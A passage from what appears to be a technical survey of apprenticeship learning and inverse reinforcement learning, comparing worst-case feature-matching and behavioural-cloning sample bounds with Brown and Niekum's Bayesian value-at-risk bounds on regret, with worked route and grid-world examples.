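An agent trained like this copies whatever the expert does. In a highway simulator, one of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The agent reproduced all five. In the nasty style, the agent's feature count for collisions was 0.133, compared with 0.117 for the human driver. Nobody had written down a reward for any of the styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not report how well the agent did by the driver's own standard.

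In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game so that an agent could do better than a poor expert. The agent picks a policy, then an opponent picks the feature weights that make the agent look worst relative to the expert. The designer has to define each feature so that more of it is never bad, and the opponent can use only non-negative weights. The agent's return is then at least the expert's return plus v* − ε, where v*, the value of the game, is never negative. This value is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature.

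In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the game-playing agent drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, left the road and hit 2.23 cars per second. From the same demonstrations, the game-playing agent learned to drive at medium speed without hitting anything. The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad, not from the demonstrations. If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. When every feature appears in both forms, v* is zero and the agent goes back to imitating the expert.

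### How many demonstrations feature matching needs

So far we have assumed that the expert's feature counts are known exactly. In practice the agent estimates them by averaging over m demonstrated trajectories, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a large error. For m independent numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by more than τ is at most 2exp(−2mτ²). If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted count in one trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so we multiply the counts by 1 − γ before applying the inequality.

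There are k features, and the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than τ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2k·exp(−2mτ²). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and τ equal to (1 − γ)ε gives

m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2(1 − γ)²ε²)

With this many demonstrations, every estimated count is within ε of the expert's true count with probability at least 1 − δ. The gap to the expert is then at most the largest measured gap plus ε. Without the added ε, the measured gap is only an estimate. This bound holds for all policies and all allowed weights at once, so the agent can train its policy on the same demonstrations.

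The number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε² because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many demonstrations. The number of features matters much less, since it appears only inside the logarithm.

Abbeel and Ng's requirement is larger:

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

They reserve half of ε for the algorithm's imperfect match, and a straight-line distance can be √k times the largest gap in any one feature. The tolerance for each feature therefore shrinks from ε to ε/(2√k), which multiplies the number of demonstrations by 4k. Syed and Schapire's requirement has 18 in place of 2k, if the agent makes no other approximations. Their requirement avoids the factor k, but allowing features between −1 and 1 multiplies the number of demonstrations by 4, and dividing ε by 3 multiplies it by 9.

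Trinh and colleagues report what the two formulas require on grid worlds at 95% confidence:

| Threshold for normalised regret | Syed and Schapire | Abbeel and Ng |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,654,126 | 1,624,056 |
| 0.2 | 913,532 | 406,014 |
| 0.3 | 406,014 | 180,451 |
| 0.4 | 228,383 | 101,504 |
| 0.5 | 146,166 | 64,963 |

The formulas give these numbers for four features and γ = 0.95. Syed and Schapire's requirement is 18/8 = 2.25 times Abbeel and Ng's in every row, although Brown and Niekum call it "even tighter". It is smaller only when there are more than nine features. Brown and Niekum's grid worlds had eight, for which the constant is 18 in Syed and Schapire's formula and 16 in Abbeel and Ng's. The difference comes more from the proofs than from the algorithms, since Syed and Schapire believed their sample-size analysis would also apply to Abbeel and Ng's method.

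The table also mixes units. Its numbers can only be reproduced by entering the threshold for normalised regret as ε, which is a difference in raw return. If a random policy had a regret of 5 in raw return, a normalised regret of 0.1 would correspond to ε = 0.5. Abbeel and Ng's formula would then give 64,963 demonstrations instead of 1,624,056, and the simpler requirement derived above would give 4,061. Even 4,061 is far too many for a person to give, and Bayesian methods need orders of magnitude fewer.

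With few demonstrations, the formulas give no information because their bounds exceed the largest possible regret. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, each cell has exactly one feature, the absolute weights add up to 1 and γ is 0.9, so regret cannot exceed 10. Solving Syed and Schapire's formula for ε gives a bound of 101.9 after one demonstration. (Brown and Niekum report 142.59, which does not follow from the settings they state.) The bound drops below 10 only after 104 demonstrations.

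Hoeffding's inequality covers even the case where feature counts vary as widely as possible between trajectories, but they rarely vary that much. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, where returns cannot exceed 100. Their formula requires about ten million trajectories to guarantee a gap of at most 1 with 95% confidence. In the experiment, the agent approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories.

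### Copying actions directly

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state, without using features. Its guarantee instead assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known class Π. The guarantee holds for any reward whose total over a trajectory of H steps lies between 0 and some maximum B.

The traditional analysis starts from the average error rate per step. A single wrong action may take the agent into states the expert never visited, so an error at any of the H steps can reduce the total reward by up to B. With n demonstrations, the error rate falls in proportion to log|Π|/n, so the gap to the expert is at most a constant multiple of HB·log|Π|/n. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then B = H and the bound grows with the square of the trajectory's length.

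Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the factor H by comparing whole trajectories. For deterministic policies, the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let p be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert somewhere along one of the expert's trajectories. As long as they agree, they pass through the same states and collect the same rewards, so the gap is at most pB. A policy that disagrees with probability p matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Summing over the class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches all the demonstrations has

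gap to the expert ≤ B · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

With a million candidate policies, B = 1 and 95% confidence, 169 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, and 1,682 guarantee 0.01. The number grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because a single contradiction rules out a policy, whereas the error of an average shrinks slowly.

But a million policies is a small class. A neural network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^320,000 policies, and by the same formula, a gap of 0.1 then requires about 2.2 million demonstrations. If the agent has to learn a separate rule for each time step, with no shared parameters, the factor H also reappears.

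When the expert acts partly at random, no single action rules out a policy, so Foster and colleagues choose the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The gap still has no separate factor of H, but in general it shrinks only as B·√(log|Π|/n). They also trained agents to control a simulated walking robot and play an Atari game, using trajectories of different lengths. When rewards were scaled to the same total, longer trajectories did not increase the gap.

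Later work confirms that these rates are hard to improve. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves a lower bound of order H/√n for learning from recorded demonstrations when the expert is random and possibly suboptimal, which matches the earlier result. Rounding continuous actions to a finite set adds a separate error that more data cannot remove. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents that infer a reward with d linear features and then use it to imitate the expert. If the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the agent's trajectories and the expert's shrinks as d/n. Cloning achieves the same rate with policies built on d features, so inferring the reward first does not improve the rate in that setting.

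These guarantees concern the policy that produced the recorded actions, including any actions the expert did not intend. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* studies an expert who slips with probability η at each step, taking a random action instead of the intended one. The number of demonstrations an agent needs to approximate the intended policy from recordings alone grows exponentially with the trajectory's length, even if the agent knows η and how the slips are distributed. A rough reason is that a recording of H steps contains no slips with probability (1 − η)^H. If η = 0.1 and H = 50, only about one recording in 194 is free of slips. If the agent can instead ask the same error-prone expert what to do in the states the agent itself reaches, the requirement grows only as H².

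### Learning against a finite class of rewards

Cloning requires an assumption about how the expert behaves, even though the agent will be judged only by the true reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (October 2025) instead assumes that the true reward belongs to a known finite class 𝓡, and it lets the expert choose among equally good answers in any way.

Choosing a policy that gives the recorded answers the highest probability can fail here. Suppose that only the answer 0 is right under one candidate reward, and both 0 and 1 are right under a second. If the expert always answers 0, both rewards fit the expert's answers. A learner that settles on the second may answer 1 to every new question, and all of those answers are wrong if the first reward is the true one.

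The paper's algorithm avoids this by hedging between the candidates. In the simplest case, answers are either right or wrong and the expert is always right. Every candidate reward starts with a weight of 1, and for each question the learner does the following:

1. It gives the answer that has the largest total weight of candidates in its favour.
2. It sees the expert's answer and removes every candidate under which that answer is wrong.
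3. It doubles the weight of every remaining candidate under which its own answer was wrong.

Step 3 is justified even though the learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, because that answer had at least as much weight in its favour as the expert's. The weight added in step 3 therefore never exceeds the weight removed in step 2, and the total never rises above its starting value, |𝓡|. The true reward is never removed, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes, 2^M is at most |𝓡|, so M is at most log₂|𝓡|. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions follow, while a simple majority vote among the remaining candidates could make about half a million.

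Suppose the candidates for r are 4, 10 and 20, and the agent must first choose a route from B. The detour is better for two of the three values, so the agent takes it. If the expert then takes the shortcut, the agent has made its only mistake, and it drops 10 and 20 and doubles the weight of 4.

If the expert is sometimes wrong, the learner can't discard a candidate after one bad fit. It lowers and raises weights gradually instead, with a step size λ between 0 and 1. For every reward in the class, the totals over all questions then satisfy

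learner's regret ≤ (1 + 2λ) × expert's regret + log₂|𝓡| / λ

The learner's and the expert's regrets are both measured against the best possible answers. If there are 1,024 candidates and the expert's regret over 10,000 questions totals 500, then with a step size of λ = 0.1 the learner's regret is at most 1.2 × 500 + 10/0.1 = 700. The bound is 1,510 with λ = 0.01 and 1,020 with λ = 0.5. The best step size depends on the expert's regret, which nobody observes, so the user has to guess that regret.

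The method also works on a fixed set of m recorded answers. The learner goes through them once, and for each new question it picks a random stage of that pass and uses the policy it had then. If the expert's answers are all optimal, regret shrinks as log|𝓡|/m. For an arbitrary expert, the gap to the expert shrinks as √(log|𝓡|/m). Syed and Schapire's analysis would give this slower rate in both cases. The result covers single answers and tasks with deterministic transitions, such as writing text or choosing a route, but not environments like the slippery grid.

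### What a comparison with the expert leaves out

Apart from the finite-class bounds, these guarantees limit the gap between the agent and the expert, not the agent's regret. More demonstrations shrink that gap but not the expert's own regret, which also appears in the finite-class bounds. Calculating a number for the agent's regret from any of these results therefore requires an assumption about how good the expert is.

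The class must also contain the true reward. If the best weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by up to 0.01 in each state, the error in each return can reach 0.01/(1 − γ), and the gap between two returns can be off by twice that. With γ = 0.95, the error in the gap can reach 0.4, which is more than most of the thresholds in the table. More demonstrations do not reduce this error.

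All the results for recorded demonstrations are averages over situations drawn from the same distribution as the expert's. With the 169 demonstrations that guarantee a gap of 0.1, the agent can still fail completely in a tenth of cases. If those cases share a feature, such as a rare starting point, the agent may fail every time that feature occurs.

In the route example, the expert has only started from A. An agent that copies the expert there earns the same return as the expert for every r, but this doesn't show how well it does from B. Suppose someone computes the worst-case feature count bound for an agent that starts at A half the time and at B half the time, using the expert's counts from A, 4 white and 0 red. If the agent takes the detour at B, its average counts are 6.5 white and 0 red, and the bound is 2.5. If it takes the shortcut, its average counts are 2.5 white and 0.5 red, and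 the bound is 1.5. The shortcut has the smaller bound for every r, including r = 20, where it is the wrong choice.

Feature counts record where the expert went but not which alternatives the expert passed up. At A, the expert crossed three extra white cells to avoid one red cell, which is evidence about r and therefore about B.

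## From demonstrations to a probability statement about regret

Brown and Niekum's method uses this kind of evidence to give each candidate reward a probability, based on how well it explains why the expert chose those actions over the alternatives. It then calculates the assessed policy's regret under the candidates and reports an upper bound on regret that holds with high probability. A reward that the demonstrations make implausible therefore has little effect on the bound, whereas a worst-case guarantee has to allow for it.

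Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the first part of this method. They apply Bayes' rule to reward functions:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

The prior P(R) is the probability of a candidate reward before the agent sees any demonstrations. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that an expert with reward R would have made the recorded choices. The posterior P(R | D) is the product of the two divided by P(D), which makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

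### From one choice to a posterior

For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each demonstrated state s and action a:

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s. Multiplying the factors assumes that the expert follows the same policy throughout, so each choice is independent of the others given R. The demonstrations can therefore be incomplete or even consist of unconnected state-action pairs.

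In the route example, suppose that r is one of 2, 4, 6, …, 20 and that the prior gives each value a probability of 0.1. The expert at A took the route with 4 white cells, and the likelihood of that choice is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r − 3)))

A perfect expert would never take this route if r were 2, so the demonstration rules out r = 2 and leaves each of the other nine values with a probability of 1/9. If β = 0.5, the likelihood is 0.38 for r = 2, 0.62 for r = 4 and 0.82 for r = 6, and it approaches 1 for larger values. Dividing each likelihood by the sum of all ten gives the last column of this table.

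| r | Regret of the detour | Regret of the shortcut | Posterior, perfect expert | Posterior, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.094 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.111 | 0.112 |
| 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| 14 | 0 | 6 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 16 | 0 | 8 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 18 | 0 | 10 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 20 | 0 | 12 | 0.111 | 0.115 |

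The denominator of the likelihood is essential here because the expert's route has a total penalty of 4 whatever r is, so only the comparison with the other route provides information about r. Brown and Niekum keep the denominators, but Ramachandran and Amir absorb them into a single constant, even though the denominators depend on R. Taken literally, Ramachandran and Amir's formula would give every value of r the same likelihood, and the agent would learn nothing from the demonstration.

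The parameter β determines how much the agent learns from one choice. At β = 0, the expert acts at random and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the posterior approaches that of a perfect expert. Because β multiplies returns, its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. With the white cell's penalty fixed at 1, an expert with β = 0.5 picks the worse of two routes 38% of the time if its return is lower by 1, and 18% of the time if it is lower by 3. If the weights are instead scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, an expert with the same β takes the red route from A 40% of the time even when r = 20. Brown and Niekum use this second scale and set β to 100 for demonstrations without mistakes. If the expert does make mistakes, setting β too high can produce bounds that are too low.

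Repeating a demonstration changes the posterior only if the expert is noisy. If an expert with β = 0.5 takes the white route from A three times out of three, the probability of r = 2 falls from 0.043 to 0.007. Brown and Niekum delete duplicate state-action pairs because they found the likelihood sensitive to pairs that occur much more often than others. This departs from the behavioural model and can discard useful evidence. If the expert took the white route nine times and the red one once, the reduced data would contain one of each.

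### Regret under the posterior

The agent now has a probability distribution over its regret. Its value at risk at level α is

ν_α = min { z : P(regret ≤ z | D) ≥ α }

With a perfect expert, the detour's regret is 0 with probability 7/9, 2 with probability 1/9 and 4 with probability 1/9. The probability that it is at most 2 is 0.89, which is below 0.95, so the detour's 0.95 value at risk is 4.

| Route | Expert | Mean regret | 0.95 value at risk | 0.99 value at risk |
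|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Perfect | 0.67 | 4 | 4 |
| Detour | β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 4 | 6 |
| Shortcut | Perfect | 4.67 | 12 | 12 |
| Shortcut | β = 0.5 | 4.81 | 12 | 12 |

A user who tolerates a regret of 4 could accept the detour at the 0.95 level but should reject the shortcut. If the expert may have made a mistake, the agent can no longer exclude r = 2, under which the detour wastes 6 cells. r = 2 has a probability just below 5%, so it affects the 0.99 value at risk but not the 0.95 one.

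Value at risk ignores how large the regret is in the remaining cases. Conditional value at risk includes this because it averages regret over the worst 5% of the distribution. For the detour, it is 4 with a perfect expert and 5.7 with β = 0.5. Brown and Niekum note that their method could use this measure, or any other that can be computed from samples, instead of value at risk.

To measure the risk of the detour, the agent has to evaluate it under rewards for which it is not the best route. Calculating regret under only the most plausible reward would be simpler, but it would miss this risk. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the posterior's mean reward also has the lowest expected regret. With a perfect expert the mean of r is 12, and the detour is the best route for r = 12. Its regret under that reward is zero, because any policy has zero regret under the reward it was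 optimised for.

### What the prior contributes

The demonstration at A shows only that r is probably above 3. The upper end of the range comes from the prior, and the bounds depend heavily on it. Suppose the designer had allowed r to be any even number up to 50 instead of 20. With a perfect expert, the detour's 0.95 value at risk would fall from 4 to 2, and the shortcut's would rise from 12 to 40, although the expert would behave the same way.

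Even a uniform prior requires this choice, because it has to be uniform over some quantity. Brown and Niekum spread the probability evenly over all weights whose absolute values add up to 1. If the designer also knows that both colours carry a penalty, red's share of the total weight, r/(1 + r), is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so r is as likely to be below 1 as above it. After a perfect expert's demonstration at A, the probability that r is above 8, which makes the detour the best route, is 4/9, compared with 6/9 for the list of ten values.

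Ramachandran and Amir suggest matching the prior to the task. If most states have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution around zero is suitable. For a planning task where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. For adventure games, they use a prior that reflects the tendency of similar situations to have similar rewards. An informative prior can tighten the bound considerably and reduce the number of demonstrations the agent needs, but only because the designer has supplied the missing information.

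### Drawing candidate rewards

With ten candidates, the agent can list them all and calculate the value at risk exactly. It can't list every possible reward when there are eight continuous weights, and P(D) is also hard to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling avoids both problems by moving randomly from one candidate reward to another, so that the share of time spent in each region of the reward space approaches that region's posterior probability.

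At each step, the sampler proposes a reward close to the current one. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, it moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one. P(D) cancels in this ratio, so there is no need to calculate it. For example, suppose β = 0.5 and the sampler is at r = 4 and proposes a neighbouring value. It always accepts a move to r = 6, but accepts a move to r = 2 with probability 0.38/0.62 = 0.61. If it rejects the move, it stays at r = 4 and counts that value again.

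The likelihood is slow to compute because it requires the best policy for each proposed reward. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, stores the best policy for the current reward and checks whether it is still optimal for the proposed one. If not, the algorithm updates it, which usually takes only a few steps because the two rewards are similar. Brown and Niekum adapted PolicyWalk so that each step moves a small amount of weight between features and the absolute values of the weights still add up to 1. Even so, the computing time limits the method to fairly small problems, unless *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) or other work can speed up the inference.

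The complete method then takes these steps:

1. Draw N candidate rewards R₁, …, R_N from the posterior.
2. For each one, calculate the assessed policy's regret, V*(Rᵢ) − V^π(Rᵢ).
3. Sort the N regrets from smallest to largest and call them Y₁, …, Y_N.
4. Report Y_k, for a rank k that allows for sampling error.

Step 2 adds little computation. Brown points out that the sampler has already computed V*(Rᵢ), and that with linear rewards the agent needs to calculate the policy's feature counts only once.

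It is harder to know how long the sampler has to run. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior over the rewards of d states, PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps that grows as d² log(1/ε), provided that no reward is larger than about 1/d. They consider this condition harmless because rescaling the rewards doesn't change the best policy, but it does change the posterior unless β changes too, since an expert with the same β makes more mistakes when rewards are scaled down. The proof covers only posteriors that the demonstrations have not made very uneven, and it leaves out the denominators of the likelihood, so it offers little assurance for a value such as β = 100.

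### Allowing for sampling error

The obvious estimate of the 0.95 value at risk from 100 samples is the 95th smallest regret, but for a continuous distribution this is at or above the true value at risk just 38% of the time. Brown and Niekum therefore choose a higher rank.

Suppose the N samples are independent. By definition, each one falls below ν_α with probability α, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The k-th smallest regret is at or above ν_α exactly when at most k − 1 samples fall below it. Therefore

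P(Y_k ≥ ν_α) = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} C(N, i) αⁱ (1 − α)^{N−i}

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. The required rank is the smallest k for which this probability reaches the desired confidence, 1 − δ. Nothing here depends on the shape of the regret distribution. If several candidates have the same regret, as in the route example, the probability can only be higher.

For N = 100 and α = 0.95, the 99th smallest regret fails as an upper bound on ν_α only if fewer than two samples reach ν_α. The probability that none do is 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006, and the probability that exactly one does is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.031, so the confidence is 96%. For the 98th smallest it is 88%, so the 99th is the lowest rank that gives a bound with at least 95% confidence.

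Brown and Trinh and colleagues derive the same sum, but their printed formula for k leaves out the −1 and so gives 98 in this case. A program that numbers its list from zero would still pick the 99th value. Brown and Niekum's original paper used a normal approximation, which correctly gives 99 for 100 samples but is unsafe for small samples. With 30 samples, it gives the largest regret as a 95% bound, although the exact confidence is 79%.

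The largest regret is the highest available rank, and it fails only if all N samples fall below ν_α. Its confidence is 1 − αᴺ, so any bound of this kind requires

αᴺ ≤ δ

For α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 59 samples, since 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.049. The 0.99 value at risk requires 299 samples at the same confidence.

Statisticians have long used the same argument for tolerance bounds. An upper tolerance bound is a level such that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of a population is at or below it. As Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026) explain in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, this is equivalent to an upper confidence bound on a quantile. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017) apply it to nuclear waste in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*. From caesium-137 measurements of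 21 objects, the highest being 156.67 becquerels per square centimetre, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 86.7% of all the objects were at or below that level. An agent can draw more candidate rewards without asking the expert for anything, whereas further measurements of waste are costly.

Drawing more samples can tighten the bound. In the route example with β = 0.5, the detour's exact 0.95 value at risk is 4. With 100 independent samples, the bound is the 99th smallest regret, which is 6 in 93% of runs because r = 2 usually turns up at least twice. With 10,000 samples, the margin for sampling error is much smaller, and the bound is 4 in more than nine runs out of ten.

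### Correlated samples

Successive rewards from a Markov chain are not independent, since each is a small step away from the last or a repeat of it. Bajgar and colleagues explain that when a sampler proposes random jumps, large jumps lead to many rejections and small ones to strongly correlated samples. This correlation makes the binomial argument overstate the confidence. In an extreme case where the sampler records each reward ten times in a row, 100 samples contain only 10 independent ones. The largest regret is then an upper bound on the 0.95 value at risk with 40% confidence, instead of the 99.4% that 100 independent samples would give.

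A common remedy is to discard the beginning of the chain, which depends on where the sampler started, and keep only some of the later rewards. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves 495. Whether keeping every 20th reward is enough depends on how fast the correlation between rewards fades. If it shrinks by the same factor at each step, a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours falls to 0.12 after 20 steps, but a correlation of 0.99 falls only to 0.82.

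Later work often keeps fewer samples. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects 200 and generally reduces them to 50. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects between 200 and 1,000, depending on the environment, and uses every other one. Both papers use the samples to choose which demonstrations to request, a task that does not require a bound on a quantile. Fifty samples, even if independent, would give at most 92% confidence in a bound on the 0.95 value at risk.

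Keeping fewer samples also doesn't help if the sampler never reached some region of plausible rewards. Suppose two groups of rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, but the rewards between them fit poorly. A sampler that takes small steps may stay in one group for the whole run. The recorded regrets can then look stable even though they leave out half of the posterior.

### What the two probabilities refer to

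In a 2018 talk, Brown and Niekum summarised their aim as "I'm 95% confident my performance is ε-close to optimal." But their method produces a statement with two probabilities, which are easy to confuse because users often set both to 95%.

The first, α, is a probability under the posterior. If the detour's exact 0.95 value at risk is 4, the candidate rewards under which its regret is at most 4 have a combined probability of at least 0.95, given the demonstrations, the prior and the behavioural model. The second, 1 − δ, concerns only the sampling. If someone ran the sampler many times on the same demonstrations, the reported level would be at or above the value at risk in at least 95% of the runs. More computing can make the sampling error as small as the user likes, but the bound then approaches 4. A bound below 4 requires more demonstrations or different assumptions.

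If the samples are independent, the two can be combined into one figure. A further draw from the posterior has a probability of at least 99/101, or 98%, of falling at or below the 99th of 100 sorted regrets, because without ties it is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the order, and ties can only raise the probability. A user can therefore say that regret is at or below the reported level with a probability of at least 98%, averaged over the randomness in the sampling. This is still a probability under the posterior.

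Neither probability accounts for mistaken assumptions. If r is really 30, the shortcut's regret is 22, but the agent reports a bound of 12 because the prior stopped at r = 20. The agent would expect the expert to make the same choice at A if r were 20, so that choice does not reveal the mistake. Further samples would make the agent more certain of the bound of 12. The same applies if the expert does not choose as the behavioural model describes, or cares about something no feature captures.

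### A credible bound is not a frequency guarantee

A bound computed from a posterior is a credible bound. A confidence bound instead provides a frequency guarantee, which means that if the expert gave many different sets of demonstrations for the same true reward, the bound would hold for at least 95% of them, whatever that reward is. Brown first formulates the problem in frequency terms, with a fixed reward R* and a bound that should rarely be below the true regret. But the algorithm that follows bounds the value at risk under the posterior, which does not provide a frequency guarantee. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that, in general, credible intervals need not have the stated coverage at each value of the unknown quantity.

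The difference appears in the route example even when all the assumptions are correct. Suppose the expert has β = 0.5 and gives one demonstration at A, and the agent calculates the detour's exact 0.95 value at risk. The bound is 4 if the expert takes the white route and 6 if the expert takes the red route, which makes small values of r much more likely. The detour's regret exceeds 4 only when r = 2, so the bound always holds for every other r. When r = 2, the regret is 6, and the expert takes the white route by mistake 38% of the time. The bound is then too low, so for this value of r it holds only 62% of the time.

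Averaged over the ten values of r, the bound holds 96% of the time. This is expected, because *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* proves that credible intervals have the stated coverage on average over the prior. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) explains that this average corresponds to a real success rate only if the prior matches the distribution that the true values come from. If a company sold the robot to many owners whose values of r were spread evenly over the ten possibilities, about 96% of them would receive a valid bound. An owner with r = 2 would be much less likely to receive one.

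In many statistical problems, more data removes the difference between a credible interval's actual and stated coverage. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites John Hartigan's 1966 proof that, for a single unknown number, this difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The result requires that the data eventually determine the unknown number, which demonstrations often do not.

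If a perfect expert only ever starts from A, each value of r from 4 to 20 keeps its probability of 1/9, however many demonstrations the expert gives. The detour's 0.85 value at risk is 2, because its regret is at most 2 with probability 8/9. If r is 4, the regret is 4, so the bound of 2 is wrong every time. Averaged over the prior, the bound still holds 90% of the time, because it holds for the nine other values of r.

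One could try to adjust the posterior until its bounds hold at the stated rate. Pourmohamad and colleagues do this by resampling their data and tuning a parameter that controls how concentrated the posterior is. They can compare the resulting bounds with quantiles of their measurements, but an agent that learns from demonstrations has no measurements of its regret.

Researchers can choose a true value themselves and measure how often the bound holds for it. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports a check of this kind for a different estimation problem. In a run with 1,000 different true values, about 5% of the 95% intervals missed the true value. The researchers then picked 20 of the missed values and generated 1,000 new data sets for each. The intervals missed between 37 and 54 times per 1,000, so the miss rate was roughly right at those values too. A similar check on regret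 requires a reward function that the researchers know and the agent does not.

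## Testing the bounds with a reward hidden from the agent

In a simulation, researchers can create such a reward themselves. The usual test has four steps:

1. Draw a true reward R* at random, usually from the agent's own prior.
2. Work out how an expert with that reward would act, and generate demonstrations.
3. Give the agent the demonstrations and the environment, but not R*, and let it compute a bound on the regret of some policy.
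4. Use R* to calculate the policy's true regret and compare it with the bound.

Repeating this for many rewards gives two scores. Accuracy is the share of trials in which the bound is at or above the true regret. Bound error is the bound minus the true regret, which measures how tight the bound is. Brown and Niekum report both because an agent could get perfect accuracy by always giving a very high bound.

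In the route example, suppose an experimenter draws r from the ten values 2, 4, …, 20, and an expert with β = 0.5 makes one choice at A. The detour's regret cannot exceed 6. An agent that always reports 6 has 100% accuracy and an average bound error of 4.8. An agent that reports the exact 0.95 value at risk has 96% accuracy and an average bound error of 3.1.

### Random grid worlds

Brown and Niekum's main test used 200 random 9×9 grids with eight features. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. For each grid, they drew feature weights from the prior, computed the optimal policy and recorded 100-step trajectories. They averaged regret over nine starting cells, but each demonstration began from only one of them, so an agent given a single demonstration had seen none from the other eight.

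They then compared their bound with the Hoeffding-style bound of Syed and Schapire, using policies that the agent had learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm:

| Demonstrations | 0.95 value at risk | 0.99 value at risk | Hoeffding-style bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |
| Average accuracy | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The paper describes these figures as bounds in one place and as average bound errors in another, but the gap between the methods is far too large for the discrepancy to matter. The Hoeffding-style formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to give a bound of 0.94. The comparison does make the Bayesian bound look better than it should, because anyone could have given the maximum possible regret of 10 as a bound without watching the expert. The 0.95 bound is about 11 times lower than 10 after one demonstration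 and 75 times lower after nine.

An accuracy of 98% is close to what the theory predicts. Brown and Niekum kept 495 sampled rewards per trial and used the 478th smallest regret as the bound. If the samples were independent draws from the correct posterior, the true regret would be at or below that bound in at least 478/496, or 96%, of trials. With 200 trials, chance alone typically shifts the result by about a percentage point. The agent's β was 100 even though the simulated expert never made a mistake, which probably made the bounds slightly more cautious than necessary.

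In another experiment, Brown and Niekum started from the optimal policy for R* and replaced the actions in up to 64 of the 81 cells with worse ones. After one demonstration, accuracy fell as the number of changes grew, except for the 0.99 bound. After nine demonstrations, accuracy also tended to fall but stayed above 95%. The method treats R* as one more draw from the posterior, which is correct if the assessed policy depends only on the demonstrations. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected here because these policies depended on R* itself and were altered to do worse under it. The same problem could arise outside a simulation if someone who knew the expert's wishes supplied a policy designed to violate them.

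Trinh and colleagues ran a smaller check on 5×5 grids with four features, using normalised regret. At the 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 levels, the bounds were high after one or two demonstrations, but both the bounds and the bound errors were close to zero after five or six. The bounds held in almost every grid, even at the 0.90 level, which allows for a failure in one grid out of ten.

Such high accuracy is partly due to easy cases. When the learned policy is optimal, its regret is zero, so no bound can be too low. In the route example, the detour has no regret for seven of the ten values of r. The 0.95 bound holds 96% of the time overall, but only 87% of the time when the detour has any regret.

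### Ranking three driving policies

Brown and Niekum's driving test does not measure accuracy. It checks whether the bounds rank three policies sensibly after a single demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. The worst-case feature count bound ranked the safe policy last, as described earlier, but the Bayesian bound put all three in the right order:

| Assessed policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature count bound | Bound on 0.95 value at risk |
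|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
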